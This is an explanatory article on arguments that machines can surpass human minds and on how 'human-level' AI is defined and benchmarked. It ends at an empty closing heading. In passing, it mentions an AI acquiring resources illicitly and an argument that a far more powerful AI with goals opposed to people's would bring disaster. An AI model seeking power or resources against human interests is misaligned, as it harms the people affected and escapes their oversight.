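# Machine advantages over human cognition: pooled compute, recall, consistency, and what "human-level" AI means

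## What is the argument that machines can outdo human minds?

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the argument from machine advantages is that machines could come to think better than any person because they need not share the biological limits of the human brain. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and rest every night, and it declines after some decades. Philosophers and computer scientists have made versions of this argument since the 1960s. Much of the writing on superintelligence, meaning an intellect far above the best human one, starts from some form of it, as does much of the concern about AI safety.

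Modern versions of the argument use several technical terms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it does its task well. The weights then hold what the model has learned. They are stored in a computer file, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run many instances of the model, each called a copy. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the subject, points out that the computing power that trains a model can also run many copies of it. A copy's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to finish a task.

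A machine is human-level at a task if it can match human performance, and superhuman if it does better than the best human. "Human-level" is hard to define precisely because people differ and no one person is human-level at everything.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Human brains do human-level thinking, so human-level thinking is physically possible.
2. Evolution built those brains under limits of skull size, energy, signal speed, fatigue and lifespan.
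3. Machines can escape these limits, or work under far looser ones.
4. Therefore machines can exceed people.

The argument also needs the premise, which its defenders often leave unstated, that people fall well short of the best possible performance on many tasks that matter. Without it, the conclusion does not quite follow, because lifting a limit helps with a task only if the limit was holding performance down. A larger brain, for example, would not help people play noughts and crosses better, because they can already play it perfectly.

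The usual argument that machines can outdo human minds is based on evolution. AISafety.info argues that evolution cannot plan ahead, and that humans are merely the first generally intelligent design that worked, which is unlikely to be close to the best one. The online book chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls human ability "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker" that results from slow neurons and the size of skull that can pass through a birth canal. This is a good reason to doubt that brains are optimal overall, but a weaker reason to expect a large gain on any particular task, because evolution may have brought humans close to the best possible performance on some tasks.

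### History

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) brought the subject of intelligent machines to BBC radio, on the Manchester discussion programme The '51 Society. A decade later, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) made a specific claim about machine advantages, observing that machines able to communicate with one another could act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow.

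*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good's best-known paper on the subject, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In passages collected by organism.earth, he expected computers' basic pulses to become about a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do many things in parallel. He also granted that people were better at imagining. He thought the odds of such a machine being built in the twentieth century were better than even, but none was.

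Others also named dates, and *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the debate, collects several. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the word "singularity" for this prospect in 1983, later predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

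None of the premises above mentions a date, so missed dates do not undermine them. Missed dates are some evidence of how hard such machines are to build, and Chalmers treats them that way. He notes that pioneers of one method after another made predictions that looked reasonable at the time, and argues that the failure of those predictions should change our prior beliefs.

### The advantages, item by item

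Premise 3 is the one on which writers have spent the most effort. The fullest short list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in an excerpt that forms the body of AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI. Bostrom names ten advantages, the first five in hardware and the rest in software:

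1. Speed of computational elements: a processor runs through its steps far faster than neurons can fire.
2. Internal communication speed: signals inside a machine can travel at the speed of light, so it can be much larger than a brain and still work as one unit.
3. Number of computational elements: skull and metabolism cap the number of neurons, while builders can keep adding hardware.
4. Storage capacity: a machine can hold more in mind at once, and more in long-term memory.
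5. Reliability, lifespan and sensors: transistors make fewer errors than neurons, do not tire after a few hours, and can take in data from millions of sensors.
6. Editability: varying a parameter in software is easier than varying living tissue.
7. Duplicability: a program can have as many exact copies as the hardware will hold, whereas a child starts out knowing nothing that its parents learned.
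8. Goal coordination: identical copies with a common goal avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper human groups.
9. Memory sharing: copies can pass on what they have learned by exchanging files.
10. New modules, modalities and algorithms: a machine can have built-in equipment for engineering or programming, as people have for sight.

Bostrom suggests that a machine could have dedicated machinery for designing software, as the brain has for vision. Seeing a room feels effortless because of that machinery, even though it takes an enormous amount of calculation. Textbook geometry takes much less calculation but feels hard because the brain does it with general-purpose thinking.

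Digital minds could have all ten advantages, but Bostrom did not claim that the machines of 2014 had them. He wrote that the brain still compared well with digital computers in raw computing power, though the top supercomputers were by then within the range of plausible estimates for the brain.

Two years before the book, Sotala (2012) sorted much of the same material into four categories in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He used "digital mind" to mean either an upload (a human mind copied into software) or an artificial general intelligence built from scratch.

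- Hardware advantages are more speed, more parallel processing and more memory.
- Self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules and a motivation system that the mind can change.
- Co-operative advantages are copying, co-operation without self-interest, better communication and the transfer of skills.
- Human handicaps are the biases that people have because of limited computation, because they model other minds on their own, or because a false belief was socially useful.

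Sotala's best evidence concerns algorithms. Performance on a production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. So a mind that could rewrite its own algorithms might gain more from that than from new chips, at least on problems where algorithms can still improve that much. The fourth category is less convincing now. Sotala thought that an artificial general intelligence might never have human biases, which was easier to believe before developers began training their leading systems on human writing.

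Sotala cautioned that these advantages are conditional, a caveat that later users of such lists tend to drop. Hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, and copying depends on having enough hardware to run the copies. Nearly all the others, including new modules, freedom from bias, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills, depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. So does some of the benefit of extra parallel power. If general intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be slow and difficult.

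The caveat applies to present systems. AISafety.info acknowledges that self-modification runs into the problem of interpretability, or working out what a model's weights do, though it adds that some kinds of modification do not require this. Machines therefore do not gain Bostrom's ten advantages all at once. Anyone with a trained model and enough chips can duplicate it immediately, but designing a new mental module for it is a research project.

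Sotala also responds to James Bach, who argued in 2010 that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to their power without changing its nature. Organisations do share some of the machine's advantages, since they can add people to work on more things at once and use rules such as peer review to fight bias. But adding staff doesn't make anyone think faster, organisations grow less efficient as they get larger, and small groups inside them divert them from their original goals. Bach's objection still holds in a weaker form, because on tasks that people can divide among themselves, a machine should be compared with an organisation rather than an individual.

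### From physically possible to feasible to build

AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) makes the most careful argument from the premises to a prediction. It uses "superhuman AI" to mean a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. Seven of its ten steps support the claim that such AI is feasible, and the other three support the claim that someone will create it.

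Steps 1 to 4 restate the argument above, including its missing premise. Human-level intelligence is possible because brains have it. Nothing suggests that brains are near the limit of intelligence, although people already do some things, such as choosing lunch from a menu, about as well as anyone could want. Artificial minds have intrinsic advantages. So a superhuman mind is very likely physically possible.

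Most versions of the argument skip step 5. Something can be physically possible even if nobody is able to make it. The water of Niagara Falls was in some exact configuration ten minutes ago, so that configuration is possible, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts gives two general reasons why an attempt like this might fail. It may be too hard to turn a description like "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" into usable instructions about where the water goes. Even with those instructions, placing the water may require finer control than anyone has, and small errors may grow until the result no longer resembles the original.

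AI Impacts then states, with little argument, that these problems do not seem to apply to superhuman intelligence. One reason may be that the waterfall is infeasible because it has to match one exact configuration, whereas the builder of an intelligent machine can use any configuration that works, and there are presumably a great many. But nobody has shown how many there are or how hard they are to find, so this explanation is only plausible. Parents produce human-level intelligence all the time, but that does not show that anyone can produce it in something other than a human brain.

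Chalmers gives two arguments that people can build human-level AI. The first, from emulation, is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulation that behaves like a person is human-level AI. Anyone who rejects this argument has to hold that something in the brain is not mechanical, or that no one will ever manage the simulation. The second, from evolution, is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. This argument is weak if intelligence required extraordinary luck or a history too complex to repeat, because evolution's one success would then be little evidence that engineers can succeed too.

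Step 6 of the AI Impacts argument is that existing systems could already do many human-like things, such as recognising images and writing passable prose, and it would be odd if doing them at full human level required completely different methods. In August 2022, AI Impacts counted this as weak support.

Three years later, with more evidence available, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) based the safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* on five assumptions. One is that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI capabilities will not stop advancing when they match those of the most capable human at a given task. The paper supports this assumption with three claims.

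The first point is that machines have already surpassed the best humans at several tasks. The paper's examples include chess, Go, shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and protein structure prediction. In chess, the top program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882. A gap that large implies that the program would score about 99 per cent of the points in a match, though this figure is rough because programs and people are rated in separate pools. These results refute any general law that machines stop at the human level, but they do not show that machines can surpass humans at every task.

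The second claim addresses that gap. AI systems have become more general, from programs that could only play chess to language models that translate, write code and solve mathematics problems. The main example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that outperformed PhD-level experts on a set of graduate science questions and ranked among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. Shah and colleagues expect AI to become superhuman at more and more tasks as this trend continues.

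For the third claim, they report that they looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal", which is fair, since they could have missed such an argument. The claim has other support. Many of the superhuman systems so far use methods quite unlike human ones, so there is no obvious reason for them to run into human limits. The program that first beat the best Go players had learned from human games, but its successors learned only by playing against themselves and still went past human level.

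Chalmers describes two possible arguments for a ceiling at the human level. The first is that humans may be at a limit point, either as intelligent as anything can be or at a local peak from which no easy path leads upwards. The second is that people's ability to create intelligence may stop exactly at their own level. He finds neither very plausible in advance. Both would require a coincidence, and machines' record in games and protein structure makes the first hard to believe, at least for those tasks.

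### Possible, likely, and soon

Writers often conflate three conclusions: that superhuman AI is possible, that it is likely, and that it will follow soon after human-level AI. Each conclusion depends on different premises, and a reader can accept the first without accepting the others.

The claim that machines can outdo human minds needs fewer premises than a prediction that they will. Three premises are enough to show that it is physically possible: brains exist, intelligence can exceed the human level, and machines have advantages over brains. Showing that it is possible in practice also requires that people can build intelligence, not just that nature has produced it. Neither conclusion depends on when anyone builds such a system or whether they want to.

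The argument that superhuman AI is likely, and not just possible, also depends on claims about what people will do. In steps 8 to 10, AI Impacts argues that superhuman AI would be worth at least about as much as the global labour market, that its makers would capture a substantial part of that value, and that things with incentives this large usually get built. It calls step 9 relatively uncertain because social or legal penalties could cancel the incentive. Chalmers addresses the same worry by adding "absent defeaters" to each of his premises. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a decision that the project is a bad idea, or active prevention. Facts about neurons and transistors don't help estimate how probable these are.

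The third conclusion, about timing, needs the most support. Chalmers distinguishes AI, which is as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades, though he does not think "within years" is unreasonable.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation on its own, since a more faithful simulation of an ordinary brain still simulates an ordinary brain. The method that first produces AI therefore affects how quickly AI+ follows.

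A shorter route to outdoing humans relies directly on the machine advantages. Shah and colleagues remark that automating present human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could produce results beyond anything people accomplish, even with no improvement in the quality of thought. Sotala's caveat applies again, because this route requires spare hardware. He describes a case in which it would be plentiful, known as a hardware overhang. If chips improve faster than software, then by the time someone writes the software for a digital mind, there may be far more computing power available than one such mind needs. Chalmers would not count the result as AI+, because he stipulates that speed alone is not intelligence, though the distinction may not matter to someone competing with the system.

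The step to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. In a 2013 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher examined what the list of machine advantages contributes to that argument. He calls the claim that future AI will have decisive advantages over people the Decisive Advantage Thesis, and finds it in two larger arguments. One is Good's, which assumes that the machine beats people at everything that designing machines requires. The other is that an entity vastly more powerful than people, with goals opposed to theirs, would probably bring disaster, so if AI+ is likely to have both the power and such goals, disaster is likely. The thesis supports the premise about power but not the one about goals.

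Danaher judges that Sotala's advantages make a reasonably powerful case for the thesis but do not establish an intelligence explosion. For that, they would have to feed back into designing better AI. Chalmers makes this precise with the idea of a self-amplifying capacity, in which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming skill is a plausible candidate. Freedom from fatigue is not self-amplifying in itself, and contributes to an explosion only insofar as it helps with a capacity that is.

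Even for the right capacity, the argument depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains continue indefinitely, but their combined effect never exceeds about 21 per cent. If each generation instead gains 10 per cent, intelligence doubles about every seven generations.

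Comparing brains with computers doesn't show which of these patterns AI research will follow. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) argues that the case for a rapid rise to superintelligence rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and names Chalmers among those who make them. By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that if AI systems come to do AI research themselves, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly.

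## What does "human-level" mean when people differ so much?

People who write about human-level AI often compare machines with different humans. Chalmers means a machine as intelligent as an average person. Shah and colleagues ask whether progress will stop at the level of the most capable human at a given task. AI Impacts uses the term for systems that match people at virtually all tasks. Machines might meet one of these standards decades before another, so two observers can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is human-level.

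At least five comparisons are in use:

- The average adult, who has no special training in the task.
- The trained professional, who does the task for a living.
- The best person at the task.
- The composite human, an imaginary person who matches the best human on every task. No real person does.
- A group of people, who can divide the work among themselves.

Each can also either allow the machine as much money and time as it needs or require it to do the job for what a person would charge.

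Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe take the same three tests, and so does a machine:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Chloe | 40 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Machine | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Composite human | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The machine's average is 20 points above each person's, and it also beats the average human score on each test, which is again 60. No human comes close to it on all three tests, but on each test somebody beats it, so it is not superhuman at any of them. An employer who can fill only one job should pick the machine. But an employer who can hire all three people, and knows which work to give to whom, gets 90 on everything and doesn't need the machine.

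The ranking also depends on how much of each kind of work there is. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this the basis of a formal definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. He measures a system's generality as its expected score on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, under a stated budget of compute, memory and time:

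G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here A is the system, τ is a task drawn at random from the distribution, B is the budget and Π is the score. If the three tests are equally common, Ana's expected score is 60 and the machine's is 80. If a share w of the work is Test 1 and the rest is split evenly between the other two, Ana's expected score is 45 + 45w, which exceeds 80 when w is above about 78 per cent. So an office where four-fifths of the work is Test 1 should prefer Ana.

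### Why one brain is not enough

The argument that machines can outdo human minds starts from the premise that human brains prove human-level intelligence is possible. AI Impacts points out that this premise is not quite right if "human-level" means matching any chosen human at any task, because no single brain can do that.

Perhaps each brain has room only for the knowledge that one career requires. A machine that could work in any career would then have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost far more to run.

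AI Impacts answers that humanity as a whole supplies the proof. Together, the world's brains can do any task as well as the most proficient person does it. Keeping eight billion people alive is expensive, but getting one task done only requires paying for the labour of the person who does it.

This accounting is fair, and the premise holds under it. It proves that a very large system can match the best human at everything while charging human prices for each job, but not that anything the size or cost of one brain can do so. It also assumes that someone can find the right person for each task, which is often the hard part of getting good work done.

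### What it costs to match a person

AI Impacts (2014) asks whether a machine that does everything a person does, but for ten billion dollars a year, should count as "human-level AI". People use the phrase for both a machine that can reproduce a person at any cost and speed and a machine cheap enough to replace one. The expensive machine matters for predicting how the public will react to human-level AI and whether such a machine might acquire resources illicitly, but only the cheap one can push people out of their jobs or make the economy grow very fast.

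In 2014 few applications cost more than about ten times as much to run as a person, which suggested that the gap between the two kinds of machine might be short. AI Impacts warned against relying on that, and results on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark later gave good reason for the warning. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88 per cent at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

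People are much cheaper. When Chollet and colleagues tested volunteers on a harder successor to these puzzles, they paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct task, or roughly $10 per solved grid. By that estimate, the o3 preview model cost about 20 times as much as a person in its cheaper setting and about 2,000 times as much in its more expensive one. The more expensive setting produced the first score to pass the nominal human baseline on the original puzzles. Whether o3 was human-level at them depends on whether the definition includes price.

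Quality raises a similar difficulty. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser but give slightly worse haircuts for much less money. If the worse haircuts mean these machines aren't human-level, machines could take over all work without reaching human level. If the machines do count because customers prefer them at that price, then anything buyers prefer to a person's work might count too. A microscope would be superhuman by that test, since laboratories will pay more for one than for another human observer. Requiring machines to replace people in every job would be too strict, because a few diners will always want a human waiter.

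### The first machine with every human skill

Picturing human-level AI as an artificial colleague who is about as good as everyone else is also misleading because a machine's skills may be uneven. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, argues that if a machine's skills develop independently and at different rates, it will be far better than people at many of them by the time it acquires the last human skill. She notes that a human-level AI completed in 2015 would already have been much better than any human at arithmetic.

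Her conclusion depends on the skills being fairly independent. If one underlying ability drove all of them, they would reach the human level together and the resulting machine would seem quite ordinary. Calculators show that arithmetic is independent of other skills, and the uneven abilities of current AI systems suggest that this is true of other skills too.

If Grace is right, asking how long AI will take to get from human-level to superhuman is partly a mistake, because AI will be superhuman at many tasks before it is human-level overall. AI Impacts adds that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets the definition. A machine that could do everything except write a good joke would not meet it, but would affect the labour market just as much as one that did.

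### Four definitions and the people in them

The strictest well-known definition comes from the 2016 and 2022 expert surveys on AI progress, which AI Impacts quotes: "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider whether machines could do the work rather than whether anyone would adopt them.

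This definition is clear about cost and covers every task, but it does not specify which workers the machine must outperform. A respondent who pictures the typical worker in each job should give an earlier date than one who pictures the best, even if both expect the same progress. If the standard is the best worker in each job, the machine has to outdo the composite human. On either reading, Grace's argument implies that the machine would be far above human level at a great many things.

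*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper first released in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. An Emerging system, at the lowest level, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system is better than all humans. A system can be rated on one narrow task, as the protein-folding program AlphaFold is rated Superhuman, or on most cognitive tasks at once. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 Emerging overall, but Competent at short essays and simple coding.

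Morris and colleagues compare a system only with "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill being tested. For English writing, they would be people who are literate and fluent in English. In the table above, the machine beats two of the three people on every test, which seems enough to rate it Competent if all three are skilled. But if Ana is the only one with any training in what Test 1 measures, the machine should be compared only with her on that test. It doesn't beat her, so it falls short of Competent even though its scores are the same.

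The rule also makes the general version of each level harder to reach than it sounds. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. No human does that, because nobody matches the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high.

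Percentiles ignore time, which is central to Richard Ngo's definition in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. A one-second AGI has to be good at things like recognising objects in images, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo also sets aside how much compute the machine uses, because he expects that a machine able to do a task at all will usually be able to do it with a negligible fraction of the world's supply. The time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR publishes also measure tasks by how long they take skilled humans.

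Ngo compares AI with experts because most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding means very little. For superhuman systems, he also specifies the number of people, so a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. That is a much higher standard than the composite human, who has everyone's best skills but works alone.

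He also predicted, in a list of forecasts, that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing down effective plans across many domains. He explained that he did not mean AI would beat the best human in each domain, which is a stronger standard. The machine in the table meets only the weaker standard.

A reader of Ngo's post objected that timing only the task itself leaves out the expert's earlier study. The physicist Ed Witten can answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only because he has spent decades on the subject. Ngo replied that questions about whatever one expert happens to have been studying are not a fair test, and that months of original research should count as a months-long task. That is reasonable for a single project but harder to apply to a whole career, because an expert who spends an hour on a task always draws on years of training.

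DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), returns to ordinary people as the comparison group. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. AI systems and a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests, with the same instructions and access to tools. Each system would then get a profile showing the percentage of the sample it outperforms on each faculty.

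This baseline is much lower than a baseline of professionals. A system could be above the sample's median in reasoning and still be a poor engineer. But few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would at least match almost everyone in the sample on every faculty, and there might be nobody in the sample who does as well on all ten. Burnell and colleagues warn that such a system could still fall short of the best humans, because even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

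### A scale for the whole world

Percentiles also bunch up at the top. Someone who can do what one person in 200 can do is above the 99th percentile, and so is someone who can do what one person in a million can do. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a logarithmic scale that spreads these cases out. They define the difficulty level of a test question as

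L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the whole world population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3, and one that one person in a million can answer is at level 6. A question that half the world can answer is at about 0.3. Each extra level means that a tenth as many people succeed.

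We can learn little from a benchmark score about people who did not take the benchmark. One method could, if its scales worked, use the score to compare a system with humanity as a whole, for example by showing that it can handle questions that only one person in 1,000 could answer. The method has a separate scale for each of 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, including attention, knowledge and comprehension. A language model reads each question and rates it on every scale.

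Finding p is difficult because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues only have results from particular groups. PISA tests 15-year-olds, TIMSS tests schoolchildren in the fourth and eighth grades, and others, such as the public-domain reasoning test ICAR, have their own groups of participants. So they give a language model the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and the share who answered correctly. The model estimates how the world population would do, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language and for how much people forget after they leave school.

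To check the method, they gave models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by an average of 3 or 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a higher correlation, about 0.83, so the models apparently lost information that was in the results they were given.

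Romero and colleagues think better models and data can overcome this problem. They may be right, but the check is easier than the real task. Each subgroup is part of the group whose results the model has to predict, and everyone in that group took the same test. Going from schoolchildren to all the world's adults is a much larger extrapolation, with no actual results to check it against. Romero and colleagues also find that errors grow with cultural distance, which is a problem for a scale meant to cover everyone.

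Another problem is that the base differs between kinds of demand. When Romero and colleagues fitted B separately for each kind, they got about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a task involves), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. Level 3 would then mean roughly one person in 33,000 for volume but only one in 130 for knowledge. For comprehension it would mean almost nothing, because questions that the language model rated as harder were barely harder for people. Any errors in the estimates of p also affect these numbers, but the differences are still strong evidence against assuming that "level 3" means the same thing on two scales.

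### What do human test-takers actually score?

ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles, has one of the better human baselines. Between November 2024 and May 2025, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people of varied professional backgrounds, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids, typically spending a little over two minutes on each, and 62 per cent of the attempts succeeded. That figure includes many puzzles that were left out of the final benchmark. For the puzzles that were kept, the success rate was 66 per cent counted by grid and 75 per cent counted by task.

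Chollet and colleagues also report that at least two people solved each task in the benchmark. This 100 per cent success rate follows from how the team chose the tasks. After human testing, they kept a candidate task only if at least two people had solved some part of it within their first two tries. The figure therefore shows that the tasks are possible for ordinary people, but it doesn't show that an ordinary person can do them all.

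A system that scored 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 would therefore be in much the same position as the machine in the table, better than the average human attempt but worse than the panel. Between two and ten people tried each task, so the panel is a composite of a few people. A fair comparison with it would also let the machine try each task up to ten times and count two successes as a pass.

The original ARC-AGI has the same ambiguity. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on its private tasks and together solved all of them. *H-ARC* (2024) gave the public tasks to people recruited online, about ten per task, and found that 98.8 per cent of the tasks were each solved by at least one person. It concludes that human intelligence is in principle capable of any ARC task. This is AI Impacts' argument about the whole of humanity on a much smaller scale, and it is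 sound for the same limited purpose. Because of the ambiguity, o3's 88 per cent could pass the nominal human baseline and still be well below the scores of the two people, who were tested on a different set of tasks from the same benchmark.

Most human baselines are worse documented than these. Romero and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that researchers often tested small groups of people who were easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and reported no measure of uncertainty. That uncertainty can be large enough to change the conclusion. If a human score of 70 per cent comes from 50 independent answers, its standard error is about 6.5 points, so a model that scores 75 is not clearly better than the people tested.

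Standards now exist for reporting human baselines. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark explains how human performance was measured, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report any important differences between the tests given to people and to the AI. Access to tools is one such difference. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is what the car would replace.

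Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is at fault. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. Their answers matched the official ones 69.7 per cent of the time on average, but only 45 per cent of the time on a test of whether remarks are supportive, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. That test labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but most participants thought it fairly supportive.

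A model that scored 100 per cent on that test would only have agreed with the person who wrote the labels more often than other people do, though it would look superhuman. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which get as many answers right as people, from human-like ones, which also share people's doubts, disagreements and mistakes. They think human-like systems are the better goal for matters of taste and judgement. Their criticism does not apply to subjects like mathematics, where there is a right answer and no merit in copying human errors.

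### Should the human yardstick go?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, think researchers should stop aiming for human-level AI (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). They argue that human intelligence only seems general because people cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than a good chess program. He is good only compared with other humans, who did not evolve to play chess.

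Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that no mind is good at every possible problem, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that, and say it would matter little even if true, because people have limited time and memory and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. The two sides mostly agree about what brains can actually do, but disagree about whether "general" should describe what a brain could learn without limits or what it can learn in a lifetime.

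Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. The proposal's advantages are that it counts abilities no human has and does not treat the human level as a natural stopping point, which it was not in chess.

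But the proposal still measures AI against humans. To establish that a system can exceed humans at any task humans can do, someone has to measure the best humans at all those tasks, which brings back the composite human. Learning speed means little without a target level of performance, and the definition uses human performance as the target. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own definition covers even more tasks because it includes any task humans can do.

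Majumdar objects, more basically, that "human" is not a well-defined standard. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, so he calls human-level intelligence a sociological comparison, not a definition. This is true of the phrase on its own, but the objection applies much less to a claim that specifies the people, the tasks and the budget. His own definition already requires specifying the tasks and the budget.

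The best reason to keep comparing AI with humans is that many of the questions people ask about AI depend on how it compares with particular people, such as whether a machine can take over a job or do something dangerous that used to require a rare expert. Romero and colleagues add that a human unit is not circular. One could take the average human foot as a unit of length, divide it into smaller units, and measure anything with it, including feet. Goldfeder and colleagues make a good case that engineers should not treat human performance as the goal, but they do not show that anyone could find out whether machines outperform people without measuring people.

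In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the usual comparison. They observe that researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline, and they worry that this steers developers towards replacing people. They would rather measure how much a person or team can achieve with AI, though they would keep tests of AI on its own because those answer a different question. For the machine in the table, this would mean measuring what Ana could score on all three tests with its help, which the table doesn't include.

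### Are present systems already superintelligent?

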